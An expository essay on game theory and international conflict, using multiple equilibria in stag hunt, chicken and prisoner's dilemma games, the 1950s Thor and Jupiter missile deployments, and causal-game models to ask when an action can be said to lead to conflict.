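# Multiple equilibria and whether an action leads to conflict

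## Games, equilibria and conflict as a joint outcome

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Many of the situations it describes have multiple equilibria, meaning more than one stable outcome. Two governments with the same weapons, options and aims may settle into either peace or war, and in both cases neither gains by changing course alone. Politicians, generals and lawyers often ask whether an action will lead to conflict. If peace and war are both stable after the action, the facts about weapons and aims may not be enough to answer that question.

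A case from the late 1950s shows how hard it is to tell whether an action leads to conflict. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States decided to station two new missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter, in allied countries close to Soviet territory. The missiles were powerful but easy to destroy before launch. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) pointed out that their liquid-oxygen fuel would not keep for long in the missile, that countdowns could be interrupted, and that, if press reports were right, the planned sites had no bomb-resistant shelters. Supporters of the bases expected them to reassure the allies and deter a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter thought that missiles near the enemy, dangerous in a surprise attack but unable to survive one, would "tend to provoke rather than to deter general war". The missiles went to Britain, Italy and Turkey,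 and general war did not follow. This does not prove him wrong, because an action can make war more likely even if war does not follow.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described the general type, a weapon too exposed to survive an enemy's first strike. Its owner has a reason to fire it before losing it. The enemy knows this, and so has a reason to fire even earlier.

One government can deploy forces on its own, but war usually results from what two governments do, each acting partly on what it expects of the other. In an example from Schelling, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both men want the burglar to leave, but that doesn't determine whether anyone fires, because either may shoot out of fear that the other is about to.

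"Conflict" has many meanings, as Schelling notes. Here it means a joint outcome in which at least one side attacks, or in which both sides press incompatible claims. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) imagine a country that sends soldiers into a disputed territory. If the rival keeps its soldiers at home, the sender gains control and loses little. If the rival sends soldiers too, war could easily break out. The same move can therefore lead to conflict or not, depending on what the rival does. An outright attack counts as conflict even when the victim never fires back, but whether a government orders one will often depend on what it expects from the other side.

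### Players, payoffs and best responses

A theorist treats such a situation as a game by listing the players, each player's possible strategies, and the payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of action. If each player chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice, the strategy is that choice. Payoffs are numbers that show how much each player values each combination of strategies. They cover everything the player cares about, so a government that hates war for moral reasons has a low payoff from war even if it would win.

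A player's best response is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea and proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. A game can have more than one equilibrium.

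Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the standard reason to expect players to be in equilibrium. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and the prediction would fail. This argument yields a definite prediction when a game has a single equilibrium. When there are several, it rules out all other outcomes but doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. It also applies only to predictions that the players share. If two governments expect different things of each other, the outcome need not be an equilibrium.

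### The missile example

Suppose two states each choose once between a friendly action (hold fire) and an aggressive one (strike first). Each cell in the table gives the row state's payoff, then the column state's.

| | Column state friendly | Column state aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Row state friendly** | 5, 5 | 0, *t* |
| **Row state aggressive** | *t*, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoff *t* is what a state gets by attacking a state that has held its fire. Without the missiles, *t* is 2. When one side deploys missiles that are powerful but easy to destroy before launch, *t* rises to 4 for both sides. The owner gains more from attacking first because the missiles do great damage, and the opponent gains more because its own first strike can now destroy them. The other payoffs stay the same, which is a simplification, since a real deployment would probably also change how bad a war is when both sides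 fight it. With *t* at 4, the table is the one Myerson uses in his notes on Schelling. His published article has the same numbers multiplied by ten, which does not affect the analysis.

If both states are friendly, each gets 5. A state that switched to aggression on its own would get 2 before the deployment and 4 after it, so neither switches, and peace is an equilibrium in both cases.

If both states are aggressive, each gets 2. A state that held its fire alone would get 0, so war is also an equilibrium, both before and after. This comparison does not depend on *t*.

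In the two remaining cells, one state attacks and the other holds back. The victim gets 0 but could have had 2 by attacking. The attacker gets 2 or 4, depending on the missiles, but could have had 5 by holding back. Either state would do better by changing its choice, so neither cell is an equilibrium, with or without the missiles.

The deployment doubles the reward for a surprise attack, but peace and war both remain equilibria. (A mixed equilibrium, in which both states choose at random with fixed probabilities, also exists in each case.) Peace is better for everyone, but in the war equilibrium, Myerson writes, "neither player can improve the situation by himself." He pictures two islands whose people play this game every day. Everyone expects friendliness on one island and aggression on the other, and both expectations come true. Someone on the aggressive island who acted friendly would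 drop from the war payoff to zero.

Nash called a game "solvable" if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium, combined with the other player's strategy from another, still gives an equilibrium. The missile example is not solvable in this sense. Both states are friendly in the peace equilibrium and aggressive in the war equilibrium, but if one is friendly and the other aggressive, the result is one of the cells that both would want to leave. Nash labelled two of his own two-player examples "unsolvable" for the same reason.

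### How much trust peace requires

The missiles do change something, namely how confident a state must be in the other before it pays to hold fire. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimation, that the other will be friendly. Holding fire pays 5 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so on average it pays 5*p*. Attacking pays *t* with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, so on average it pays *tp* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding fire is better when

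5*p* > *tp* + 2(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* > 2/(7 − *t*).

Before the deployment the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. After it the threshold is 2/3.

If a government puts the chance that the other state is friendly at one half, holding fire is worth 2.5 to it, while attacking is worth 2 without the missiles and 3 with them. The deployment therefore leads it to attack when it would otherwise have held fire. A government that puts the chance at nine in ten still holds fire, which is worth 4.5 to it, because attacking is worth only 3.8 even with the missiles. A government that puts it at three in ten would attack with or without them. The deployment changes the best choice only for a state whose confidence in the other's friendliness is between 0.4 and 2/3, and the payoff table does not determine that confidence. Confidence is well above this range in the peace equilibrium, where each state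 is sure the other is friendly, and below it in the war equilibrium, where each is sure the other is aggressive.

This agrees with the argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) that states are more likely to cooperate when the gain from exploiting the other side falls and when each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. The missiles raise the gain from exploitation, but enough confidence can offset this while *t* is below 5. At *t* = 5 the threshold is 1, and above 5 even a state certain that the other will cooperate does better by attacking. If a deployment raised *t* to 6, war would be the only equilibrium, and it would be much clearer whether the deployment led to conflict.

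Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. In the version in his 1960 book, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and mutual attack 0; a lone attacker gains *h* and its victim loses *h*. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, for example through irrationality or by mistake. Restraint survives only if *P* is below a threshold of 1 − *h* for both sides, so the threshold falls as the gain from a surprise attack rises. With *h* at one half, mutual restraint can survive a risk of 0.2 on each side, but a risk of 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other leads both to attack.

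Schelling wanted to know whether small fears would multiply each other into larger ones. In this model they did not, and the players either held back as before or both attacked for certain. But he had assumed that two players who both see restraint as their best outcome will choose it. That assumption is a selection rule, which picks one equilibrium where the payoffs allow several. Without it, mutual attack would have remained an equilibrium at the low risk as well. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes the period's thinking about surprise attack and arms racing as often misguided. That criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of the threshold, but it may undermine the claim that real states face payoffs like these.

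### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Theorists call the game in the missile example a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in Rousseau, which Jervis applies to states. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay does better to chase the rabbit.

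Jervis found a ranking of this general kind in a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built, and if both built, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the fourth case, the peaceful one in which neither builds, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

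Small changes to the missile example turn it into either of the two other games that writers on conflict use most.

| Game | Payoffs | Best response to a friendly state | Best response to an aggressive state | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | *t* = 4, as above | Friendly | Aggressive | Both friendly; both aggressive |
| Prisoner's dilemma | *t* = 6 | Aggressive | Aggressive | Both aggressive |
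| Chicken | *t* = 6, and mutual aggression pays −3 each | Aggressive | Friendly | One aggressive and the other friendly, either way round |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state attacks whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at peace. Baliga and Sjöström suspect that this game is prominent in the study of international relations partly because its single equilibrium makes it convenient. They think stag hunt and chicken, which have several equilibria, fit many cases better. If they are right, much of the apparent certainty about which actions lead to war may come from the choice of game.

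Chicken fits their example of soldiers in a disputed territory if the territory is not worth risking a war. Each country wants to send soldiers if the other keeps its soldiers at home, and to keep its own at home if the other sends them. Myerson's rival-claimants game, in which two people may each claim the same asset, gives the players the same incentives.

Baliga and Sjöström also borrow two terms from the economics of competing firms. Aggressive acts are strategic complements when one side's aggression makes the other's more attractive, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other's less attractive. In the missile example with *t* at 4, a state that attacks instead of holding fire loses 1 if the other is friendly and gains 2 if the other is aggressive. Aggression becomes more attractive as the other side's aggression becomes more likely, so the acts are complements. In the chicken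 game of the table, a state that makes the same switch gains 1 if the other is friendly and loses 3 if the other is aggressive, so the acts are substitutes.

Whether a game is a stag hunt or chicken matters for predicting the response to a show of strength. Soviet leaders who took the Thor bases as a sign of a coming attack would have had more reason to strike first in a stag hunt, but more reason to back down in chicken.

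## The argument that the question has no determinate answer

In the missile example, the deployment raises *t*, the reward for a surprise attack, from 2 to 4. Peace and war are both equilibria with or without it. Someone who knew every payoff and knew that both states were rational might still be unable to tell whether the deployment leads to war. Perhaps this is because the payoffs and the states' rationality do not determine the answer. The argument for that view has four premises.

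P1. An action leads to conflict only if conflict would follow it and would not have followed the alternative.

P2. Rationality requires only that the others' responses form some equilibrium of the continuation game, the game the players face after the action (or the alternative).

P3. After the action, the alternative or both, there is a peaceful equilibrium and a conflictual one.

P4. Nothing in the description of the situation picks one of them.

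Conclusion: nothing in the situation settles whether the action leads to conflict.

P1 expresses an ordinary idea about consequences. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, mentions the view that an action's consequences are what would not have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this view, a deployment did not lead to war if the war would have happened without it.

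P2 relies on the standard defence of equilibrium, that if the players shared a prediction which was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would have reason to deviate from it. This defence may assume too much about the players. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, point out that when strangers play a game that has no precedent, there is little reason to think they will predict each other correctly. For such cases they suggest weaker standards, one of which requires only that a strategy be a best response to some belief about what other rational players might do. With *t* at 4, holding fire and attacking both meet this standard, so one state might hold fire while the other attacks. Replacing P2 with the weaker standard would therefore add possible outcomes and make the question harder to answer.

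In P4, the description of the situation means the players, their options and their payoffs. A fuller description might pick an equilibrium.

### Four pairings and three verdicts

P1 compares what happens with the missiles to what happens without them. Each of the two games has a peaceful and a warlike equilibrium, so there are four possible comparisons.

| Without the missiles | With the missiles | Each state's payoff | Verdict on the deployment |
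|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | War | Falls from 5 to 2 | It causes war |
| War | Peace | Rises from 2 to 5 | It prevents war |
| Peace | Peace | Stays at 5 | It makes no difference |
| War | War | Stays at 2 | It makes no difference |

The payoff tables are the same in all four rows, so Wohlstetter and the supporters of the Thor and Jupiter bases could have agreed on every number in the missile example and still disagreed about whether the bases would provoke or deter a war.

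We can rule out some of the pairings because general war did not follow the bases, which means the bases either prevented a war or made no difference. To decide which, one would have to know which equilibrium the governments would have played without the bases. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) discusses how far the equilibrium that people actually played should inform a judgement about the one they would have played in changed conditions. The most permissive of several possible principles does not use the actual equilibrium as a guide. Under this principle, the analyst updates beliefs about the background facts, makes the change, works out the rational outcomes again, and keeps all of them, so the result is a set of answers.

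Applied economists often assume more than this. According to *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020), some keep the selection rule the same when they predict the effect of a policy. In the missile example, a rule that always picked peace, or always picked war, would leave only the pairings in which the deployment makes no difference, so the assumption would determine the answer. The paper suggests that holding things fixed may be reasonable for small changes, such as a 10 or 15 per cent change in a policy variable, and contrasts these with a doubling, which is what the missiles do to *t*.

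### The rival claimants

The same problem also arises for one player's move in Myerson's rival-claimants game, where each of two people may claim an asset or defer to the other. In this version, the asset is worth 9, and each person loses 1 if both claim it.

| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

Conflict here means that both players claim. If player 1 defers, there is no conflict whatever player 2 does, so the only uncertainty is whether conflict follows if player 1 claims.

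The game has three equilibria. In one, player 1 claims and player 2 defers. In another, player 1 defers and player 2 claims. In the third, which is mixed, each player claims with probability 0.9. If the other player claims with probability *q*, claiming has an expected payoff of 9(1 − *q*) − *q* = 9 − 10*q*, and deferring has a payoff of 0. A player is willing to choose at random only if these payoffs are equal, which requires *q* = 0.9.

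Now suppose that player 1 claims. The chance of a clash is 0 if player 2 is playing the equilibrium in which player 1 owns the asset, 0.9 if player 2 is playing the mixed equilibrium, and 1 if player 2 is playing the equilibrium in which player 2 owns it. The last case matters to what a claim would lead to, because player 1 defers in that equilibrium to avoid the clash that a claim would cause. Even if we exclude this case because a player who departs from the expected play might not be rational, the chance could still be either 0 or 0.9.

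The three equilibria remain if a dispute can go on for some time and people can back down, as they can in real disputes. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson considers a version in which a taxi driver and another person both want a $20 note lying on the ground between them. Every minute, each can persist, at a cost, or leave. In one equilibrium the driver always persists and the other person leaves at once, in another the roles are reversed, and in the third both leave at random. If a minute of arguing costs each of them $1, then in the random equilibrium each has a 1 in 21 chance of leaving every minute, and the quarrel lasts 9.76 minutes on average.

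The same example shows a weakness in P4. The driver usually gets the money if the other person has just ridden in the taxi, but usually does not if the other person is a passing pedestrian. The options and payoffs are the same in both cases, and Myerson observes that if there were only one equilibrium, we would have to predict the same result in both. The ride gives both people a reason to expect that the driver will claim the money and the passenger will give way. So P4 is true if the situation is described only by its payoff table, but false if the description also includes the ride and the local customs about fares.

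P4 can also fail when the description gives very little detail. Myerson (2024), in *Focal Coordination and Language in Human Evolution*, argues that two animals with no cue to tell them apart could reach only the mixed equilibrium, in which both behave alike. The symmetry between the players would then determine the equilibrium, and a claim in the game above would lead to a clash with probability 0.9. Symmetry does not settle the missile example, because the states behave alike in both the peaceful equilibrium and the war equilibrium.

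### Indeterminacy, ignorance and chance

The conclusion that the question has no determinate answer is easy to confuse with the more familiar claims that the answer is unknown or that it is a matter of chance. If player 2 has already written "claim" or "defer" on a card and sealed it in an envelope, player 1 doesn't know what would follow a claim, but a spy could find out. If player 2 will instead draw a ball from an urn in which nine balls out of ten are marked "claim", no spy can discover the result in advance, but the chance of a clash is 0.9 if player 1 claims. The argument concerns a situation with no sealed choice or random draw, in which player 2 will do whatever fits player 2's expectations of player 1, and the description doesn't include those expectations.

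Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, explains why the difference between chance and indeterminacy matters to someone who has to choose. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest his money so that Omega will be rich, or spend it on a party before he goes in. In one version, he has a known 50 per cent chance of surviving as Omega. Investing is worth +100 if he survives and −100 if he does not, while spending is worth +10 if he survives and −90 if he does not. Investing averages 0 and spending averages −40, so he should invest. In the other version, it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four values are the same, but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by, and Williams finds "no recipe" for combining them.

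Nothing will ever settle whether Omega is Alpha, but in a game, player 2 will soon claim or defer, which will settle what follows player 1's action. No later event will settle what would have followed the action that player 1 did not take. Hájek distinguishes our not knowing this from there being no truth about it, and he thinks that there is often no truth about it.

Economists who estimate games from data make similar distinctions. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, list four unknowns that affect a prediction about changed conditions. One is which equilibrium the players will reach, since there may be several, so the prediction is a set of outcomes. Another is the influences on the players that the researcher can't observe, which make the prediction probabilistic. The other two concern the payoffs, because even unlimited data might not determine them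 and real data are limited. A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and perfect knowledge of the payoffs would still leave several equilibria. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, make the same point with a model of two firms that may enter or leave a market. Even a researcher who has estimated the payoffs correctly and knows which equilibrium the firms play now may find that the equilibrium after a policy change is "indeterminate under multiplicity".

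An adviser can assign a probability to each equilibrium. One who thinks player 2 is equally likely to claim or defer can calculate that a claim is worth 4 to player 1 on average, and recommend it. That may be sensible, but another adviser who puts the probability that player 2 claims at 0.95 will calculate an average of −0.5 and recommend deferring. The payoffs do not show that either adviser is wrong. If one is better informed, it must be because of evidence from outside the payoff table.

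### When only one equilibrium remains

P3 is false for some payoffs. If the deployment raised *t* to 6, the missile example would become a prisoner's dilemma, and war would be the only equilibrium. This result does not depend on P2, because each state would attack whatever it believed about the other. If the two states would otherwise have stayed at peace, it is determinate that the deployment leads to war.

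The condition in that last sentence is needed because P1 also depends on the alternative, and without the missiles war is an equilibrium too. If the states would have gone to war anyway, the missiles would make no difference. We can reach a verdict without assuming anything about equilibrium selection only if the alternative also has a single equilibrium. It would have one if mutual attack without the missiles gave each side −1 instead of 2. Holding fire would then be the better reply to both a friendly state (5 against 2) and an aggressive one (0 against −1), so peace would be the only equilibrium. A deployment that turned this game into the one with *t* at 6 would clearly lead to war.

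The table below shows whether the action leads to war for every combination. It excludes mixed equilibria and treats the condition in P1 as sufficient as well as necessary.

| Equilibria after the action | Alternative: only peace | Alternative: peace and war | Alternative: only war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only peace** | No | No | No |
| **Peace and war** | Open | Open | No |
| **Only war** | Yes | Open | No |

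P3 is therefore too weak for the conclusion. If only peace can follow an action, the action doesn't lead to war, however many equilibria the alternative has. An action also doesn't lead to war if the alternative was certain to end in war. For the question to have no determinate answer, war must be possible after the action, peace must be possible after the alternative, and at least one of the two games must have both equilibria. The missile example with *t* at 4 meets this stricter condition.

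Having the players move in turn can also remove equilibria. If player 2 sees player 1 claim the asset first, player 2 gets −1 from claiming it too and 0 from deferring, so player 2 defers and the chance of a clash is 0. This works when each player moves only once, but not always in longer games. In the model that Blevins and Jeong study, the two firms never move at the same moment, yet there can still be several equilibria.

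An arms race can have a single equilibrium too. In a model that Milgrom and Roberts describe, each of two identical states chooses how many weapons to hold. A state benefits from having more than its rival, but each extra weapon adds less than the one before. The benefit of one more weapon depends only on the difference between the two stocks, so it is the same whenever the stocks are equal. If the cost of an extra weapon rises with the number held, it equals that benefit at only one common level. Suppose the benefit is 3 when the stocks are equal, and an extra weapon costs *x* for a state that holds *x* of them. Both states then hold 3. If a new technology halves the cost, both hold 6, so the question of whether the technology leads to more arms has a definite answer. The model does not show whether the extra arms lead to war, though, because it contains no decision to attack.

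It is hard to judge how often P3 is true of real situations. Blevins and Jeong searched for equilibria in 100 million versions of their market game, each with different numbers, and found more than one equilibrium in only 3.31 per cent. The rate rose to 16 per cent among markets in which two firms could not both make a profit, the firms valued the future to a normal degree, and chances to move were not too rare. These markets resemble the situation of the rival claimants, in which only one side can profitably hold the prize. Blevins and Jeong chose the range of numbers, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the share of international crises with several equilibria. They do suggest that multiple equilibria are more common when there is a prize to fight over.

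The policy itself can change the number of equilibria. Blevins and Jeong took 10,000 versions that had several equilibria and added a subsidy for firms that enter. With a small subsidy, 86 per cent still had several equilibria, and with a subsidy four times as large, 53 per cent did. They also found that some questions have the same answer in every stable equilibrium, meaning one that the firms would return to after a small disturbance. The stable equilibria usually came in mirror-image pairs, so the share of time in which both firms were active was the same in both equilibria of a pair, but which firm held the market when only one was active depended heavily on the equilibrium. Similarly, in the rival-claimants game without random choice, one player gets the asset and nobody clashes in either equilibrium, but which player gets it depends on the equilibrium.

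### When the direction is settled

Even when a game has several equilibria, it may be possible to know the direction of an action's effect. Milgrom and Roberts proved a general result for games with strategic complements, which include the missile example. Such games have a least aggressive and a most aggressive equilibrium. If a change makes aggression more rewarding, or at least never less rewarding, neither of these equilibria can become less aggressive. Economists call results of this kind monotone comparative statics.

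If every player starts at maximum aggression and chooses a best response, the responses can only be the same or lower. The players then respond to those responses, and so on. Because less aggression by one player never raises another's best response, the levels keep falling or stay put until they settle at the most aggressive equilibrium. If aggression becomes more rewarding, the best response at each step is at least as aggressive as before, so the process settles at the same level or a higher one. Starting from minimum aggression and working upwards gives the matching result for the least aggressive equilibrium.

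In the missile example, a state that attacks instead of holding fire gains *t* − 5 if the other is friendly and 2 if the other is aggressive, so a rise in *t* increases only the gain from attacking a friendly state. The least aggressive equilibrium is peace while *t* is at most 5, and war above that. The most aggressive equilibrium is always war. A rise in *t* can therefore destroy the peaceful equilibrium, but it can't create one or remove the warlike one. While *t* stays between 2 and 4, neither equilibrium changes. Milgrom and Roberts admit that the two extremes can be so far apart that their result is of little help. In this range one extreme is peace and the other is war, which is as far apart as the game allows.

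The result also covers only the ends of the range, so it does not rule out the pairing in which the missiles prevent war. That pairing is impossible if states start from an old equilibrium and keep moving to best responses. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, report that when players adjust this way from any old equilibrium, a change that favours aggression can take them only to an equilibrium that is at least as aggressive. Two states at war would therefore stay at war, while two states at peace would stay at peace with *t* at 4 and go to war with *t* at 6.

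The thresholds from the missile example support the same conclusion. The deployment raises how confident a state must be of the other's restraint before it holds fire. If a state's confidence is unchanged, the deployment can therefore switch it from holding fire to attacking, but never the reverse. Someone who accepts these payoffs and still believes that the missiles prevent war must think that they raise each state's confidence enough to meet the higher threshold, and this claim about expectations needs separate evidence.

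The mixed equilibrium seems to contradict this, but it is weak support for the idea that the missiles make peace more likely, because it is fragile. In it, each state is friendly with a probability equal to the threshold, because that leaves the other indifferent. The deployment raises this probability from 0.4 to 2/3, so the chance that at least one state attacks falls from 0.84 to about 0.56, even though the reward for surprise attack is greater. But if each state believes that the other is even slightly more likely than 2/3 to be friendly, neither attacks, and if each believes it slightly less likely, both attack. Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, proved that under a broad class of learning rules, players will not settle on such an equilibrium when the complementarity is strict.

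With strategic substitutes, as in the rival-claimants game, the method establishes less. Vives and Vravosinos explain that in a two-player game one can reverse the order of one player's strategies, so that a "higher" outcome is one in which player 1 claims more and player 2 claims less. The result for complements then applies. If the asset becomes more valuable to player 1 alone, the two extreme equilibria can shift only towards player 1 claiming and player 2 deferring. This shows who gains, but because one player claims more and the other less, the chance of a clash could rise or fall. If the asset becomes more valuable to both, the two changes move the outcome in opposite directions under the reversed order, and the theorem no longer applies.

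## Different meanings of "leads to conflict"

According to P1, an action leads to conflict only if the conflict would not have happened otherwise. But the phrase can also mean other things. When Wohlstetter wrote that exposed missiles would tend to provoke a war, he meant that they would make war more likely. Someone else might mean that war was bound to follow, or only that it could. Whether the missiles lead to conflict has a definite answer in some of these senses but not in others.

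The table defines five senses of "leads to conflict" and shows whether the deployment that raises *t* from 2 to 4 meets each one. For comparison, it does the same for a deployment that raises *t* to 6, which leaves war as the only equilibrium.

| Sense | An action leads to conflict if | *t* rises to 4 | *t* rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing | conflict follows whatever the others do, rational or not | No | No |
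| Every equilibrium | conflict is certain in every equilibrium of the continuation game | No | Yes |
| Some equilibrium | conflict is possible in at least one equilibrium of the continuation game | Yes | Yes |
| Raised probability | conflict is more probable after the action than after the alternative | Needs a selection rule | Yes, unless war was certain anyway |
| But-for | conflict follows, and would not have followed the alternative | Needs a selection rule | Yes, if the states would otherwise have stayed at peace |

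An attack forces conflict, since one side's attack counts as conflict here, but a deployment does not, since both states can still choose not to attack. They have that choice even when *t* is 6 and every rational state would attack. If we used the forcing sense, we would therefore excuse anyone whose action causes harm through another government's predictable response, so this sense is too strict for most policy questions.

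The every-equilibrium sense excludes irrational responses, but it is too narrow, because a deployment with one peaceful equilibrium, however unlikely, doesn't count as leading to war. The some-equilibrium sense is too broad. War was already an equilibrium without the missiles, so in this sense both deploying and not deploying them lead to war, which doesn't help a government choose between them.

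Neither sense compares the action with its alternative. One can compare them without a selection rule, but only with a demanding test. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) considers changes that a designer makes to a game to improve its outcome. In one of its tests, a change passes only if the worst equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best equilibrium before it. The missiles fail because the worst equilibrium with them is war and the best without them is peace. Leaving the game alone also fails, because war and peace are both equilibria without the missiles. One could reverse the test and call the missiles harmful only if the best equilibrium with them is no better than the worst without them. They don't meet that standard either, because peace is still an equilibrium with them.

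### Raising the probability of war

The raised-probability sense is closest to what Wohlstetter meant, but it requires a probability for each equilibrium, which the payoffs do not determine. Suppose that, ignoring the mixed equilibrium, the states are equally likely to play the peace equilibrium or the war equilibrium, with or without the missiles. The probability of war is then 0.5 in both cases, so the missiles do not raise it.

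If we include the mixed equilibrium and give each of the three equilibria a probability of one third, the chance that at least one state attacks is about 0.61 without the missiles and about 0.52 with them. The missiles now appear to make war less likely, because they reduce the chance of an attack in the mixed equilibrium.

We could also assume that the states have not settled on any equilibrium, and that each state's confidence in the other is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A state holds fire if its confidence is above the threshold, which is 0.4 without the missiles and 2/3 with them. The missiles then raise the chance that at least one state attacks from 0.64 to about 0.89. All three calculations use the same payoffs.

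Replacing P1 with the raised-probability sense would therefore not give the question a definite answer. The every-equilibrium and some-equilibrium senses would each give one, but those answers would do little to help someone who wants to know what difference the missiles make.

### Causal games

A standard causal model lists variables and gives each a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Replacing a rule and recalculating the values shows the effect of a change. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues extended this method to strategic players. Their causal games contain chance events, decisions and payoffs. A decision has no rule until a player chooses one, called a policy. The model therefore has a second layer of variables for the policies and for the numbers that define the game. Arrows in this layer show which policies and payoffs each player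 takes into account when choosing a policy.

For each decision, a rationality relation lists the policies that the player could rationally choose, given everything else. It may list more than one. For example, when *t* is 4, a state that is exactly 2/3 confident in the other does equally well by holding fire or attacking, so the relation allows both. A combination of policies that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome. If each player has one decision and the relations require best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

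There can be several rational outcomes even if no player is ever indifferent. In the missile example, each state's policy depends on the other's, so peace and war can both be rational outcomes.

A causal query about such a game returns a set of answers, one for each rational outcome. For the probability that at least one state attacks, the set is {0, 0.56, 1} with the missiles and {0, 0.84, 1} without them, with values listed for the peaceful, mixed and warlike equilibria in that order. To get a yes or no, one has to ask whether something is true in every equilibrium or in at least one, or else assign probabilities to the equilibria. One can also report only the highest and lowest values. The forcing sense fits the same scheme if the query covers every possible policy instead of only the rational ones.

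An example from British home insurance shows how much the choice can matter. The regulator proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected fewer customers to switch insurer as a result. Hammond and colleagues built a simplified model with two firms. It has four equilibria before the ban, in which 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72 per cent of customers switch, and two after it, in which 0 or 43.2 per cent do. Weighting the equilibria equally, they calculated that the ban reduces switching from 36 to 21.6 per cent, and took this to confirm the regulator's expectation. But if nobody would have switched without the ban, the ban could raise switching from 0 to 43.2 per cent, a possibility the averages don't show.

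The same model supports a firmer conclusion about whether customers gain. Their average benefit is £52 in every equilibrium before the ban and £23.12 in every equilibrium after it. The ban therefore makes them £28.88 worse off on average, contrary to what the regulator expected. This result doesn't depend on a rule for selecting equilibria, though it may depend on the model's simplifications.

### But-for questions in a causal game

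But-for questions need a more detailed model, the structural causal game. It puts all randomness into background variables, so that these variables and the players' policies together determine everything else. One can then change one thing while holding the background variables fixed.

The players' policies are harder to deal with because they may change too. Hammond and colleagues mostly solve the changed game afresh, following the permissive principle from the previous section, which they call the "simplicity principle". If there is peace with the missiles, there could then be either peace or war without them.

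They also describe a "closest possible world" principle, which keeps the actual policies if the change does not alter the set of policies that could be rational. Without random choice, the missile example has the same two rational outcomes whether *t* is 2 or 4. The principle would therefore keep whichever outcome actually occurred, and the deployment would make no difference. If we allow random choice, the mixed equilibrium shifts when *t* changes, so the two sets differ and the principle no longer gives an answer. It seems odd for the answer to depend on whether we count an equilibrium that the states are unlikely to settle on.

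### Announced and unannounced changes

The effect of a change also depends on who knows about it. A pre-policy intervention takes place before the players choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention takes place afterwards, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that players cannot adapt to it, even if it makes their policies irrational, because they are not aware of it. The distinction is about what the players know when they choose their policies, which may differ from the order in which they move.

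Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who wants a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and chooses whether to go to university. A job offer is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. Its automated hiring system has data on whether applicants went to university, but not on whether they are lazy.

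The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires non-graduates, and would hire a graduate with any probability from 0 to 1 | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates, and non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Always goes | Hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with any probability up to 3/5 | 7/2 |

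Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university, and the firm does not find out before setting its hiring policy. University costs the worker 3/2 on average. If the hiring system accepts all graduates, the worker's expected utility is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. If everyone had expected the worker to stay away, the system might reject all graduates, and the worker would get −3/2. Hammond and colleagues report these two values. Values in between are also possible, because in the equilibrium where the worker never goes, the system can hire graduates with any probability. If that probability is one half, the worker would get 1.

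They contrast this with an announced lottery that sends the worker to university with probability one half. Because the firm knows about the lottery, it can infer nothing from a degree about whether the worker is lazy. Its best policy is to hire everyone, because hiring a random applicant is worth 1/2 to it and rejecting one is worth −1/2. The worker always gets the job and goes to university half the time, so the only possible expected utility is 5 − 3/4 = 17/4.

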